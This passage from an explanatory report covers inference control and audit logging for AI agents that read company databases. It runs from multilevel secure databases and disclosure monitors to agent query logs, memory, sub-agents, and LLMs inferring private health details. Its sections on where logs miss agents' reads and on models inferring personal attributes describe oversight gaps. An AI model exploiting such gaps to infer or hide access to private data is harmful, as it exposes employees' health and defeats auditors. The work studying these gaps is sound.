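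To fill that gap, Fabbri and LeFevre used the first six days of the log to group users who tended to open the same patients' records. One group was the cancer centre. They then counted an access as explained if the patient had an appointment with another member of the user's group. The templates explained over 94% of all accesses on the seventh day.

That figure helps auditors decide where to look first, but it doesn't measure the share of accesses that were proper. A repeat access counts as explained even if nothing explains the first one. In the hospital trial of warning emails, a repeat-access template would have marked most of the unwarned staff's repeat accesses as explained. The first access would still show up as unexplained if the log went back far enough to include it.

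The check on false explanations was also lenient. Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of invented accesses, each pairing a random user with a random patient. At the grouping level they preferred, over 90% of the explained accesses were real, but that share fell to 66% when they added laboratory, medication and radiology records. Real snoops don't choose patients at random. Someone curious about a colleague's patient is likely to be in that colleague's group, so the template would explain the access.

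The unexplained accesses were often innocent too. Nurses who set up intravenous lines all over the hospital had some of the highest numbers of unexplained accesses, because the data didn't record which patients they had been called to treat. If the seventh day was typical, someone would still have to examine up to 270,000 accesses a week. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data Exchange* (2026) lists the limited context in logs and the lack of validated measures among the gaps that early work of this kind exposed.

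An agent has no appointments, so its log entries would need to name the person it is working for. The method could be quite effective against careless reading. If Dr Dave asks about Alice and the agent opens every record in the hospital, the templates will explain its access to the records of Dr Dave's patients and those of close colleagues, and leave the rest for review. The templates would help much less if the task covered every patient, since the task would then explain every access.

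### Whole tables and interchangeable records

The last query in the sick-day table returned every record. Removing any row changes the answer, so every record is indispensable, and the query is suspicious in an audit for Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev or Eve. In a company of 5,000, it would be suspicious in an audit for any employee. Agrawal and colleagues happened to use a query like this in their speed tests, one that returned a whole table of suppliers. Each audit was for one supplier picked at random, so by their definition every audit had to flag the query.

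The finding is correct, but it doesn't help much. A clerk who asks for staff with more than six sick days leaves a log entry that shows what the clerk was looking for. An agent can load the whole table and pick out Ben and Eve in its context, and its log entry will look the same as one from an agent calculating next month's pay. If twenty accounts load the table every morning, an audit for anyone's leaked figure returns all twenty. Goyal and colleagues let the reviewer count a query only if it reached more than a chosen number of the protected records. This separates bulk reading from single lookups, but it can't show which of the bulk readers picked out Eve's record.

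The log still proves that the database sent Eve's record to those accounts. It also rules out accounts that never queried the table as direct recipients, and the company can use it to identify whose data were exposed if one of the twenty accounts turns out to have been hacked. The backlog may narrow the list further. If Eve's seventh sick day was a Tuesday, an account that last loaded the table on Monday received a count of six, which doesn't match the seven the manager mentioned.

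The opposite failure occurs when either of two records would be enough to produce the same answer. Suppose a clerk asks whether anyone has taken more than six sick days. Ben and Eve both have, so the answer is yes. Removing either record alone doesn't change the answer, so neither is indispensable under the plain comparison, and the query passes both audits.

Agrawal and colleagues partly repair this. When a query removes duplicates from its answer, they test the version that keeps them, which here would give one yes for Ben and another for Eve, so both records become indispensable. Ramamurthy and Shiriraghav's comparison has no such rule, but it lets a reviewer protect a group of records and remove them all at once. Removing Ben and Eve changes the answer to no, so the query is flagged. With either method, the reviewer can rerun the query on the rebuilt data and prove the clerk learned that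 at least one of the five had been off for more than six days. Clearing the query in an audit for Eve alone is defensible, since the answer doesn't distinguish Eve from Ben.

The plain comparison, which removes one text at a time, is harder to defend when both records are about the same person. The roster and the parking request each show that Eve leaves at noon three days a week. If an agent's search tool answers yes when asked whether she does, removing either text alone leaves the answer unchanged, so the comparison indicates that neither was needed. Removing both would reveal the dependence, but the reviewer must first know that the two belong together. A collection of 300 texts contains 44,850 pairs and almost 4.5 million sets of three. Tests of which text influenced a model's answer have the same difficulty.

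If the agent retrieved the two texts itself, instead of asking the tool a yes/no question, each text is indispensable to the query that fetched it. An auditor can then prove from the log that the agent received both texts, regardless of which one it relied on.

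## Inference control in multilevel secure databases

A log audit can prove that an agent received both the roster and the parking request, but it can't determine what the two imply together. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers working mostly on military systems tried to make databases detect when permitted facts lead to a secret one. They studied multilevel secure databases, in which data have classification levels, such as Unclassified and Secret, and users have clearances. A user may read an item only if their clearance is at least as high as the item's level, and an agent running under that clearance must obey the same rule.

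Here is part of the database of an invented air base:

| Flight | Loading bay | Cargo | Level of the cargo entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 1 | Food | Unclassified |
| 72 | 3 | Missiles | Secret |
| 73 | 2 | Engine parts | Unclassified |
| 74 | 3 | Missiles | Unclassified |

The flight numbers and bays are all Unclassified. So is the cargo of flight 74, because the base announced that delivery to the press. A dispatcher without a clearance can read everything here except the cargo of flight 72. But everyone at the base knows that each bay is equipped for only one type of cargo. Flight 72 shares a bay with flight 74, which is carrying missiles, so the dispatcher can infer that flight 72 is carrying missiles too.

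The system enforced the reading rule perfectly, and a better-built one would have produced the same result. Ashby and colleagues say that a system rated A1, the US Defense Department's top security class, is no more effective against this problem than one rated B1, a much less demanding class.

### Inference and aggregation

Aggregation is often confused with inference. In aggregation, each item is harmless, but the owner has decided that a collection of them is sensitive. The standard example is an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified even though each entry is unclassified. Ashby and colleagues complain that it is hard to tell whether this rule protects the size of the agency, the staffing of one department, or the identity of certain employees. They describe inference as a weakness that people adopt aggregation rules to reduce, sometimes without having worked out which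 inference they are worried about.

That makes the limit hard to set. They describe a technology company in which anyone may see one employee's degree subject but not the full list, which would show which secret technologies the company works on. They ask whether the limit should be ten employees, ten percent, or everyone with blue eyes. Some researchers considered such rules fundamentally unsound.

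An auditor will nevertheless find aggregation easier to police than inference, because it only requires counting. If more than 300 of 1,000 entries are sensitive together, one scheme divides the entries into ten blocks of 100 and gives each user three blocks. Some users will need an entry from a fourth block, a problem that a running count of the entries each user has read would avoid. Ashby and colleagues warn that a determined adversary can escape notice by collecting slowly, and an agent can easily look up one number a day for years. The count will still reveal this, provided nobody resets it and it includes everything the agent's sub-agents have read.

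Sometimes two pieces of data are sensitive only in combination. Thuraisingham's *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties* gives the example of names and salaries that are unclassified separately but classified together. A user can fetch names with employee numbers, later fetch salaries with employee numbers, and use the numbers to match them. The remedy is to remove the employee number from one of the unclassified tables and keep the link between names and salaries in a third table with a higher classification. The ordinary reading rule then protects the pairing, whether the reader is a person or an AI agent. This remedy won't work for Eve's roster and canteen order, because the canteen needs to know who each lunch is for.

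### Cover values

The existence of a record can also be secret. Suppose a database holds a Secret record for flight 75, and a clerk without clearance tries to enter an ordinary flight with the same number. If the database rejects the number as taken, the clerk learns that a secret flight exists. If it overwrites the old record with the new entry, the secret record is lost.

The solution is polyinstantiation, in which the database keeps both records and treats the level as part of what identifies each:

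| Flight | Cargo | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Blankets | Unclassified |
| 75 | Missiles | Secret |

The clerk sees only the blankets, and an officer with a Secret clearance sees both rows. The base can also create such a pair deliberately, using the lower-classified row as a cover story. Ashby and colleagues mention a proposal to generate cover stories automatically, as a long-term goal.

People may act on a cover value. If a flight's cargo is falsely listed as blankets, a planner without a clearance, or the planner's agent, will reserve a lorry for them. The cover also has to agree with everything else the reader can see. If the fuel order for flight 75 implies a load of 18 tonnes, a cargo entry of blankets is hard to believe. Few dispatchers would compare cargo entries with fuel orders, but an agent could do it for every flight in the table and use the mismatches to identify which flights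 the base had disguised.

### Finding channels at design time

Much of the early work aimed to remove inference channels before anybody used the database. Ashby and colleagues quote a basic principle from Catherine Meadows that an item should be classified at least as high as anything that affects it. The missiles determined which bay flight 72 was given, so the bay should be Secret. But the missiles also affected the fuel order, the guards' rota and the choice of crew. If the base made all of these Secret, the dispatcher would have very little left to work with.

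Matthew Morgenstern's sphere of influence, from 1987 and 1988, is everything a reader could infer from a core of data. A program calculates it by applying the known rules repeatedly, adding each conclusion to the core, until nothing new appears. If the core is the open part of the flight table plus the rule about bays, the sphere includes the cargo of flight 72, so there is an inference channel. To find which data create the channel, the program works backward from the secret.

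Some facts only make a secret more likely, and Morgenstern and Dorothy Denning had a measure for that. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about a secret y, in bits, and Hₓ(y) the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows x. Then

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y)

If a flight could be carrying any of four cargoes with equal probability, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A fact that rules out two cargoes removes half the uncertainty, so its value is 0.5. A fact that identifies the cargo has a value of 1. Denning and Morgenstern admitted that the remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to determine in practice. The measure also ignores how much work the inference takes. For instance, an encrypted message usually determines the original text, but trying every key is infeasible. Channels that a designer once dismissed as too laborious, such as comparing thousands of fuel orders, may be worth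 reconsidering now that an agent can do the comparing.

Thomas Hinke's method (1988) treats the database as a network of links between different kinds of data. Suppose the base also has an open table of the equipment in each bay. The network then has a direct link from flights to cargo, which is Secret, and a second, open path from flights to bays to equipment. A program can search for such second paths. DISSECT, a prototype from the research institute SRI International, did this using the keys that connect tables. It could also work out which entries to reclassify, based on costs the designer had assigned.

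The designer still had to judge whether the two paths meant the same thing. Another path also links a flight to its destination and then to the goods that the destination usually imports, but it reveals little about what is on board. According to Ashby and colleagues, Hinke's technique finds simple chains but misses more complex inferences. Merlin, a later tool from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, also missed genuine inferences.

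Su and Özsoyoğlu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, study inferences from dependencies between columns. A functional dependency X → Y holds if records with the same X always have the same Y. At the air base, bay → cargo holds, so a reader who knows this needs only one unclassified record from a bay to infer the cargo in its other records. The designer can block the inference by raising the classification of some columns. Su and Özsoyoğlu prove that doing so with the least possible loss of information is NP-complete, so every known exact method may become very slow in large cases. That is tolerable because the designer runs the calculation only once. A bigger problem is that reclassification can't protect data that is already public, such as the cargo of flight 74, which was in the newspapers.

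UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* points out that a dependency can also hold in the stored data without anyone having declared it. Donald Marks turned this into a useful test, which Ashby and colleagues summarise. The database can't trace reasoning that relies on outside knowledge, but it can compare the starting fact with the conclusion if it stores both. Suppose flight 76 had also left from bay 3, carrying tents. Then nobody could have a valid rule for deducing the cargo from the bay with certainty, because the data would contain a counterexample.

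This is one of the few guarantees in the field that apply to a language model with unlimited general knowledge as well as to the dispatcher. But it is narrow. A reader may still judge missiles more likely than tents, or may know something else about flight 72 that sets it apart from flight 76. In a small table, the test will also flag coincidental patterns. The guarantee covers only secrets stored in the database, and the company never stored Eve's diagnosis.

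SRI's researchers, including Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel, distinguished three kinds of inference channel by how complete the reader's reasoning is. In a deductive channel, the open data are enough to prove the secret. In a probabilistic channel, the open data raise the secret's probability above an acceptable limit. An abductive channel falls between the two, because the reader could complete the proof by assuming something more. For flight 72, a program that has the table but not the rule about bays can work backward from the missiles and find that the proof needs this rule. The designer then has to estimate whether an uncleared reader would know it.

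AI agents change the result most through that estimate. The missing pieces in Eve's case are a few facts about dialysis, and the designer should assume that a current language model can supply them. But a model won't have learned the rule about bays in training if nobody outside the base has written it down, so the base can still keep it from an agent unless it appears in a safety notice that the agent can open.

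### A monitor that works out the consequences

A designer who restricts columns in advance has to plan for a reader who fetches everything. A database that checks each query can leave all the columns open and withhold data only when a particular reader is about to complete a chain of inference. In 1987, Thuraisingham's *Security checking in relational database management systems augmented with inference engines* proposed adding a reasoning program to the database. Brodsky, Farkas and Jajodia (2000), in *Secure databases: constraints, inference channels, and monitoring disclosures*, developed the idea into a Disclosure Monitor, which adds such a program to the usual reading rule.

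The monitor remembers what each user has already received. Before it releases a new answer, it adds that answer to the user's history and applies the known constraints until they yield nothing new. The resulting set is called the closure. If the closure contains anything above the user's clearance, the monitor withholds the answer. Here is a run for the dispatcher, with the constraint that flights from the same bay carry the same cargo:

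| Request | What the answer would add to the closure | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo of flight 71 | 71 carries food | answers |
| Bay of flight 72 | 72 uses bay 3 | answers |
| Bay of flight 74 | 74 uses bay 3, so 72 and 74 carry the same cargo | answers |
| Cargo of flight 74 | 74 carries missiles, so 72 carries missiles | refuses |

The dispatcher learns nothing about the cargo from this refusal. After the third answer, the dispatcher knows that the two flights carry the same cargo, so the monitor would have had to refuse no matter what the cargo was.

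If the dispatcher asked in a different order, the refusal would be a leak. Suppose the monitor first gives the dispatcher the cargo and bay of flight 74, and the dispatcher then asks for the bay of flight 72. If the monitor refuses because the true answer is bay 3, but would have answered had it been bay 1, the refusal reveals bay 3 and therefore the missiles. A simulatable monitor would avoid this but, as usual, would refuse some queries unnecessarily. Brodsky and colleagues describe one mode that uses the actual data and another that uses only the queries.

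Instead of asking these questions one at a time, an agent may load the open part of the table in a single query. The monitor then computes the closure of the whole result before releasing any of it, finds the channel, and has to withhold something, such as the bay of flight 72. This works regardless of what the agent intends to do with the table or how long it reasons about the data afterwards. For the constraints it holds, the monitor limits what the agent can conclude, which a log of the same request could not do.

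Like the sum auditor, though, the monitor needs a record of what the agent already knows. If nobody enters the press release about flight 74, the monitor will give the agent both bays. Ashby and colleagues also raise the problems of how long to keep each user's history and how to handle pooled answers, which are routine with sub-agents.

Instead of refusing a query, LOCK Data Views, a project of the period that also kept histories, could raise the security level of the answer or of the program requesting it. Some newer systems similarly label everything an agent derives from protected data.

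### Refusing and lying

Related work on controlled query evaluation goes back to Sicherman and colleagues in 1983. In this work, the secrets are statements, such as "flight 72 carries missiles". In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) aimed to protect such statements even from users who reason from prior knowledge and earlier answers. Their framework covers refusing to answer, lying, and combining the two.

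Suppose the dispatcher asks whether flight 72 carries missiles. If the system refused only when the answer was yes, a refusal would reveal that the flight carries them. The system must therefore either refuse whatever the answer is or always say no, which is a lie if the flight carries missiles.

A system that lies to protect secrets must keep its lies consistent, or a user can combine its answers to infer a secret. In one example, flights 72 and 75 both carry missiles, and each fact is secret. A dispatcher asks whether at least one of them does, and the system says yes, since this doesn't reveal which. The dispatcher then asks about flight 72, and the system lies and says no. The dispatcher can now conclude, correctly, that flight 75 carries missiles. To prevent this, the system must also treat "at least one of the secrets is true" as a secret and lie in reply to the first question. As the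 list of secrets grows, more and more innocent questions get false answers. Combining lies with refusals can make the system more cooperative than using either alone.

For an agent that does real work, refusals seem clearly preferable to false answers. An agent can report that the database refused a query, so whoever reads its report will know that something is missing. A false answer would look like every other answer in the report. The agent may also detect a false answer by checking it against other sources. If the database listed flight 74's cargo as food, the press release would contradict it, and the agent would have reason to doubt every answer it had received from the database about cargo.

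A more recent paper, *Dynamic Controlled Query Evaluation over DL-Lite Ontologies* by Bonatti, Cima and colleagues, applies the method to ontologies, which are collections of data with logical rules attached. It is aimed at data that link information from public organisations and private citizens, which are closer to what an agent might search than a table of flights.

### What no checker can do

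Thuraisingham showed in 1990 that the general inference problem is unsolvable. This means that no program can correctly decide, for every possible combination of database, inference rules and classification levels, whether there is an inference channel from the permitted data to a secret. The proof belongs to recursion theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute, according to a US National Science Foundation grant abstract on Grantome.

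A standard argument shows that no algorithm can always determine whether an inference channel exists. Inference rules can be powerful enough to describe how a computer program runs, with each rule giving the program's next state from its present one. If the starting state is Unclassified and the statement "the program has stopped" is Secret, a reader can infer the secret if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could always detect such a channel could therefore tell whether any program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

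Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer had noted earlier that, for most inference systems of interest, the question of whether an inference channel exists is at best semidecidable. A program that tries all possible derivations will find a channel if there is one, but may run forever if there isn't.

I would not, however, blame this theorem for the trouble with agents.

It applies to rules that can express any computation, and designers can choose weaker ones. The air base has a finite number of flights, bays and cargoes, so the monitor always finishes computing the closure in a finite number of steps. For ordinary tables with simple queries and declared constraints, the check can be fast.

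The more serious limit is that the controller must contain the inference rules that the reader will use. Ashby and colleagues argue that no general solution exists because nobody can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning. Even with a perfect algorithm, a controller with an incomplete list of rules will approve an answer that reveals the secret.

In Eve's case, the missing rule would link her hours, diet and lifts home to dialysis. If the company had entered that rule and converted its rosters and canteen orders from free text into facts a program can process, a monitor could have withheld the parking request from anyone who had read the other two documents. But nobody at the company would have thought to write the rule, and there must be thousands more like it for other illnesses, and for pregnancies, debts and job applications.

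### Taking the rules from the web

Staddon, Golle and Zimny, in *Web-Based Inference Detection* (2007), tried to get the missing rules from the web, on the grounds that it contains a large part of what the public knows. Let C be the documents that someone plans to release, R the reference documents, and K(X) everything that follows from a collection X. The danger is in

Diff(C, R) = K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R))

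which is whatever follows from the two collections together but from neither alone. Their example is a biography that the FBI released after removing the person's name. It still contained words such as "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a Google search for those three returned pages about the Bin Laden family.

The method automates that search with a program that picks out the most distinctive keywords in the documents, searches the web for combinations of them, and extracts the most distinctive keywords from the pages it finds. If any of these are on a list of sensitive words, the program flags the combination for a person to review. In the related slides *Web-based Inference Detection*, Chow, Golle and Staddon (2007) derive rules from words that tend to appear on the same pages, but acknowledge that the web does not contain all human knowledge.

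In one experiment, Staddon and colleagues took the Wikipedia biographies of 234 people from California and 106 from Illinois, removed the names, and extracted 20 keywords from each. They searched for the top keyword, then the top two, and so on, ignoring results from Wikipedia itself. For almost everyone, ten or fewer keywords were enough to bring up the person's name in the first three results. These people were prominent enough to have a Wikipedia page, so the result is weak evidence of how easily the method would identify a canteen customer.

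A second experiment is closer to Eve's case. The program took 30 keywords from the Wikipedia article on sexually transmitted diseases and searched for all 435 pairs. The top result mentioned such a disease for 306 pairs (70%), compared with 108 pairs (25%) when the program used 30 general medical terms. For alcoholism, the shares were 48% and 9%. Some of the pairs it found would be useful to anyone censoring medical records, such as naltrexone and acamprosate, two drugs used to treat alcoholism. But a method that flags a quarter of all pairs of general medical terms still leaves many pairs for a reviewer to check.

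It was also slow, taking about 20 minutes per biography. Google allowed each registered developer only 1,000 searches a day, so the team used 17 registrations. Computers and search services have improved, but covering every set of three keywords from 300 documents with 20 different keywords each would still take about 36 billion searches.

A language model can avoid most of this, because it can read the documents together and propose a conclusion without trying every combination. The company could have a model read everything that the planning office can open and ask it what the collection reveals about anyone's health. Thuraisingham discussed the same kind of test for data mining, the automated search for patterns in data, in which someone runs the tool on the permitted data to see whether anything sensitive comes out. The objection was that users might have other tools. A company that supplies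 its own agent is better placed, since it can test the same model that the agent uses. Even so, it can't try every question, and a model that finds nothing today may find something after an upgrade or with a differently worded prompt.

If the test shows that Eve's dialysis can be inferred, the company can close that channel, perhaps by letting only canteen staff see the canteen orders. But the test will also have created a file of the staff's probable illnesses, which needs stricter protection than any of the data the test was run on.

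## What a log captures when an agent reads whole collections

The planning office of the five-person company is about to change its shifts and asks its AI agent which employees regularly leave at noon, and why. The answer is somewhere in the company's 300 rosters, canteen orders and parking requests. Suppose these texts are stored in one database table. The agent can access them in several ways, and each leaves different traces in the database's log.

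pgAudit, a free add-on for the PostgreSQL database, is a typical logging tool. It records nothing until an administrator chooses which kinds of statement to log. After that, a request for the whole table produces a line like this, usually preceded by the time and the account name:

```
AUDIT: SESSION,1,1,READ,SELECT,,,select * from office_texts
```

The administrator can add the number of rows to the log, and any values that the program sent separately from the statement, but both options are off by default. If the agent's software sends the query "texts where employee = ?" and supplies the name separately, the default log doesn't show whose texts the agent read. No option adds the data that the query returned. Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view*, the access log of a large commercial cloud database, lists the user, tables and columns for each query, but it doesn't list rows or values either.

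### SQL that the agent writes itself

People who know a database can go straight to the table they need, but an agent usually has to explore first, and in SQL each step of that exploration is a query. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley proposal for redesigning databases around agents, reports a test in which OpenAI's o3 model attempted 22 tasks twice each. Every task needed data from two separate databases. The model sent an average of 12.67 SQL queries per attempt, including about seven to explore tables and columns, four to try part of the task and one to try all of it. Hints about where to find the relevant data reduced the average to 10.38.

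Newer models query about as often. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), three agents averaged 9 to 10 database queries per task, though one averaged 38.5 on its hardest task. In commercial use, the total number of queries is growing quickly. MotherDuck's *Agents Don't Query Like Humans Do* reports that agents ran 29 times as many queries as people on the company's cloud database in one month of 2026. The median agent query scanned 7,000 rows and came 4 seconds after the previous one, compared with 200,000 rows and 60 seconds for people. The human figures cover only people who typed queries into MotherDuck's own interface, so the 29-to-1 ratio is probably too high.

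The agent's exploratory queries help a reviewer. For the noon task, the log might contain, in order, a request for the list of tables, a request for twenty sample texts, a search for "noon", and a request for everything about Eve. A colleague who already knew where the rosters were would have made only the last request.

The sample is harder to reconstruct because a request for any twenty rows, in no stated order, can return different rows each time. Even rerunning it on data rebuilt from a backlog, as Agrawal and colleagues do, may not return the texts that the agent received. The agent can also look at old results without a new query. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the software saved any tool result over 10,000 characters to a file that the agent could reopen. Snowflake's access log likewise omits requests for an earlier query's stored result.

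Reviewers also need to know whether an agent sent the query. Snowflake's query log began marking such queries in July 2026 (*New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views*, 2026). It marks an outside agent's queries only if the customer has set up the account or connection as an agent's, so queries that an agent sends through an analyst's ordinary login would presumably look like the analyst's own.

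Liu and colleagues propose that agents attach a "brief" to their queries, a plain-language note of what they are trying to find out and how exact the answer must be. The briefs are meant to save time by letting the database skip work the agent doesn't need. A log that kept them would also give reviewers a stated reason for each query, but a drawback is that the agent writes the reason itself.

### Search by meaning

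Free text is awkward to search in SQL, because one roster may have "noon" where another has "12:00" or "before lunch". Many agents therefore search by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The search service computes an embedding for the agent's phrase and returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to it. A search for "low-potassium diet" could return Eve's canteen order even though the order doesn't contain the word "potassium", so part of the inference happens in the search.

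These searches may need a separate log. Snowflake introduced one for its text-search service only in April 2026 (*Monitor Cortex Search requests (Preview)*, 2026), and customers have to turn it on. According to Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Search requests*, the log includes the search phrase, the maximum number of results, the user and whether the request succeeded, but it has no field for the passages returned. To find out what the agent received, a reviewer would have to repeat the search on the index as it stood at the time, and the index changes whenever the texts do. Still, a reviewer can learn far more about what the agent was looking for from the phrase "low-potassium diet" than from `select *`.

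Someone with a copy of the index might not need the search service. Lahjouji and Colaco point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, that attackers can recover text from embeddings.

### Questions inside the SQL

Some databases can now use a language model to read the texts as part of a query. *Semantic Operators* (2024), which introduced a system called LOTUS, defines a semantic operator as a data transformation that the user specifies in ordinary language. In the reference version, a filter calls the model once for every row, so filtering the company's texts takes 300 calls. A join calls it once for every pair of rows, so comparing the table with itself takes 90,000 calls. *Sema* (2026), a later system, has the same reference join.

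Snowflake sells functions of this kind, which Liskowski, Chen and colleagues describe in *Cortex AISQL* (2025), and they mention similar ones in Google BigQuery and Microsoft's Azure SQL. With them, the agent could send:

```
select employee from office_texts
where AI_FILTER(PROMPT('Does this suggest a long-term illness? {0}', text))
```

This route leaves more information in the database log than any other. The question is in the statement, so the log entry contains it, and an online auditor could refuse it before a model reads any of the texts.

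The entry doesn't include the model's verdict on each text. Snowflake's *CORTEX_AI_FUNCTIONS_USAGE_HISTORY view* adds the function, the model and the amount of text processed in one-hour windows, which is enough for billing but not for an audit. Rerunning the statement may not recover the verdicts, because a model can answer differently the second time. To save money, Cortex AISQL also sends most rows to a cheap model and only the doubtful ones to a stronger model, using thresholds that it learns from samples during the run. This undermines the test for an indispensable record, because if Ben's name disappears from the answer when the reviewer removes Eve's text, the reason may only be that a threshold moved.

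A filter evaluates each text separately, so it would probably miss Eve's dialysis, which takes three texts to infer. Another Snowflake function, AI_AGG, condenses a whole column of text in stages, following an instruction, and could combine the three texts. The log would contain that instruction too.

A company could therefore let its agent access the texts only through such functions, so that every question about them is recorded in the log. But it would have to exclude the functions that write free text, because the agent could use one to copy out the collection.

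### One retrieval and forty questions

At 10:02 the agent sends `select * from office_texts` and loads all 300 texts into its context. It lists the names of the five employees who regularly leave at noon. The manager who asked for the list then asks whether each of them is likely to be ill, pregnant, in debt, drinking too much, religious, caring for a relative, looking for another job or planning to retire. The agent answers all forty questions from its context.

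The database log contains one line, from 10:02. An audit for any employee would flag it because the query returned the whole table, but nothing in the line points to Eve or to anyone's health. If the agent had instead sent forty SQL queries, each naming an employee, a reviewer could at least have seen whom the manager was interested in.

The software that runs the agent can keep a fuller record. Snowflake's *Monitor Cortex Agent requests* describes traces for agents that run on Snowflake's own platform. The traces include the conversation, the planning steps, and each tool's inputs and outputs, so they would contain all forty questions. Snowflake prevents anyone from editing them, although certain administrators can delete them. If the agent runs elsewhere and only connects to the database, whoever runs it holds the conversation and can choose whether to share it.

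How often agents read in bulk is unclear. MotherDuck's median of 7,000 rows suggests most agents' queries are small, and many only read table descriptions. But one of Ma and colleagues' datasets has 95 MB of free-text records about software vulnerabilities, and agents pulled those records into context to clean and match them. A single bulk read was enough for the forty questions.

### Summaries, memory and sub-agents

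The agent may not need to open the texts at all. Suppose the company runs a program every night that reads the new texts and writes a short profile of each employee. Eve's mentions her noon finishes, her diet and her lifts home. The log shows the nightly program reading the texts and the agent reading only the profiles, where someone has already put the three clues side by side. (Whether automated reading of this kind counts as a query at all is a matter of dispute in US surveillance law.)

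If one SQL statement reads the texts and writes the profiles, Snowflake's access log records which columns the new data came from, so a reviewer can trace the profiles back to the texts. If an outside program writes the profiles, the log shows a read and a separate insertion, linked only by the account and the time. If the profiles are in an ordinary file, the database has no record of the agent reading them. *AgentSM* (2026) notes that companies often keep descriptions of their database tables in offline files for agents to consult.

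Memory causes a similar problem over time. Say the agent saves a note in May about Eve's absences, and a different manager asks about her in June. The agent answers from the note, so the June log is empty. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data an agent stores for one user can resurface for another. They also found no existing control that fully meets the obligation to delete such data, so the note may outlast the roster it came from.

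Liu and colleagues want to build a shared memory into the database that holds the results of earlier queries so agents don't have to repeat them. They acknowledge that sharing answers between agents working for different people raises privacy concerns. The memory would also make the log less useful, because the better it works, the fewer queries there are to record. An account could routinely receive data through the memory from a table it had never queried.

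Sub-agents spread the evidence over several accounts, and the lead agent may have no log entries of its own because their reports to it don't pass through the database. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a benchmark in which total exposure, counting such internal channels, was well above what the final answers alone showed. Snowflake's new mark doesn't help much here because it identifies the type of agent that directly invoked a query, not the agent that delegated the work.

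### A ceiling on what the database contributed

There is a good argument that retrieval logs constrain an agent, however much it processes the data afterwards. The agent can't extract more information from the data than they contain, a limit that has a precise form in information theory.

Let S be the secret, R the retrieved data, W the agent's background knowledge and Y everything the agent outputs. I(S;R|W) is the average number of bits by which R reduces the uncertainty about S for someone who already knows W. If R and W are all the agent has, then

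I(S;Y|W) ≤ I(S;R|W)

The proof starts by splitting what R and Y together reveal about S in two ways:

I(S;R|W) + I(S;Y|R,W) = I(S;Y|W) + I(S;R|Y,W)

The second term on the left is zero because the agent made Y from R and W, so someone who has R and W learns nothing more about S from Y. Any random choices the model makes while writing are unrelated to the secret. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows.

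Y can stand for all forty answers at once, so asking more questions, reasoning for longer, or using more sub-agents on the same data doesn't raise the upper bound. A complete record of retrieval therefore puts an upper bound on what the database can have contributed, even if nobody recorded the questions.

A complete log is most useful when the retrieval was narrow. Suppose the agent reports that Eve is on dialysis, but the log shows that it retrieved only Ben's and Dev's rosters, which have no bearing on her health. The agent could not have learned about the dialysis from those rosters, so it either guessed or relied on something it already had. The company should look at the prompt and the agent's other sources.

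An answer with few possible values can also give only a little information on average. The number of employees with no sick days can only be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so it gives at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on average. If Ben's figure is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 31, finding it out takes 5 bits, so the count will usually leave much of it uncertain. But a particular answer can give more than the average limit. If the count is five, Ben must have taken no sick days, and the manager has learned all 5 bits. A yes-or-no secret contains at most one bit, so a single yes-or-no answer can be enough to reveal it.

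R must also include everything the agent received, even refusals and error messages. Snowflake's access log omits failed queries, so a reviewer would also need the company's query log.

When an agent reads whole collections, the ceiling on what it could learn is usually too high to rule out any inference. If the 300 texts average 500 characters, they take up more than a million bits, while the answers to forty yes-or-no questions contain at most 40 bits. A reviewer could try to work out what the texts imply about each employee, but the answer depends on W.

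More background knowledge can raise the ceiling. Eve's three texts contain almost no information about dialysis unless the reader knows about kidney disease, in which case they make dialysis likely. A ceiling calculated for a reader with little background knowledge may be far too low for a language model, and nobody can list everything a model knows. The true ceiling assumes the best possible use of R and W, so a real model may infer much less than the ceiling allows.

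The formula holds only if R and W are all the agent has, and unlogged memory and indexes break that condition. The agent retrieved nothing in June, so a reviewer who looks only at that month's log gets a ceiling of zero, even though the agent's answer about Eve came from the company's own data. The reviewer could keep the formula valid by counting the May note as part of W, but it would then show only that June's queries added nothing. For the ceiling to cover what the database contributed over both months, R has to include every retrieval that fed the agent's memory, indexes and profiles, whichever account made it.

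The company can reduce what the agent could infer by letting it retrieve less. A search tool that returns at most ten texts per request would need at least 30 requests to deliver the whole collection, and each request would leave a log entry. If the noon task gives the agent only the rosters, and the agent has no memory or profiles, a complete log proves that it never received the canteen order or the parking request. Eve's roster alone is at least as consistent with an afternoon course as with dialysis.

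## How much language models infer from permitted data

The company can't tell from a ceiling of a million bits whether an agent will work out that Eve is on dialysis. Experiments are more informative, because researchers have given models ordinary texts and tables and counted how often the models' conclusions about people were right. Nobody seems to have tested anything like the whole noon task. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that tests an agent across databases, documents and memory under a single privacy policy, so the evidence covers only parts of the task.

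### Personal details from ordinary comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) is the usual starting point, though its models are long out of date. The researchers collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and had GPT-4 guess eight attributes of each user, such as age, income and location. They also spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles themselves. Where they were fairly sure of a label, GPT-4's first guess matched it 85.5% of the time, with rates from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. They estimate that the model cost a hundredth as much as a human reader.

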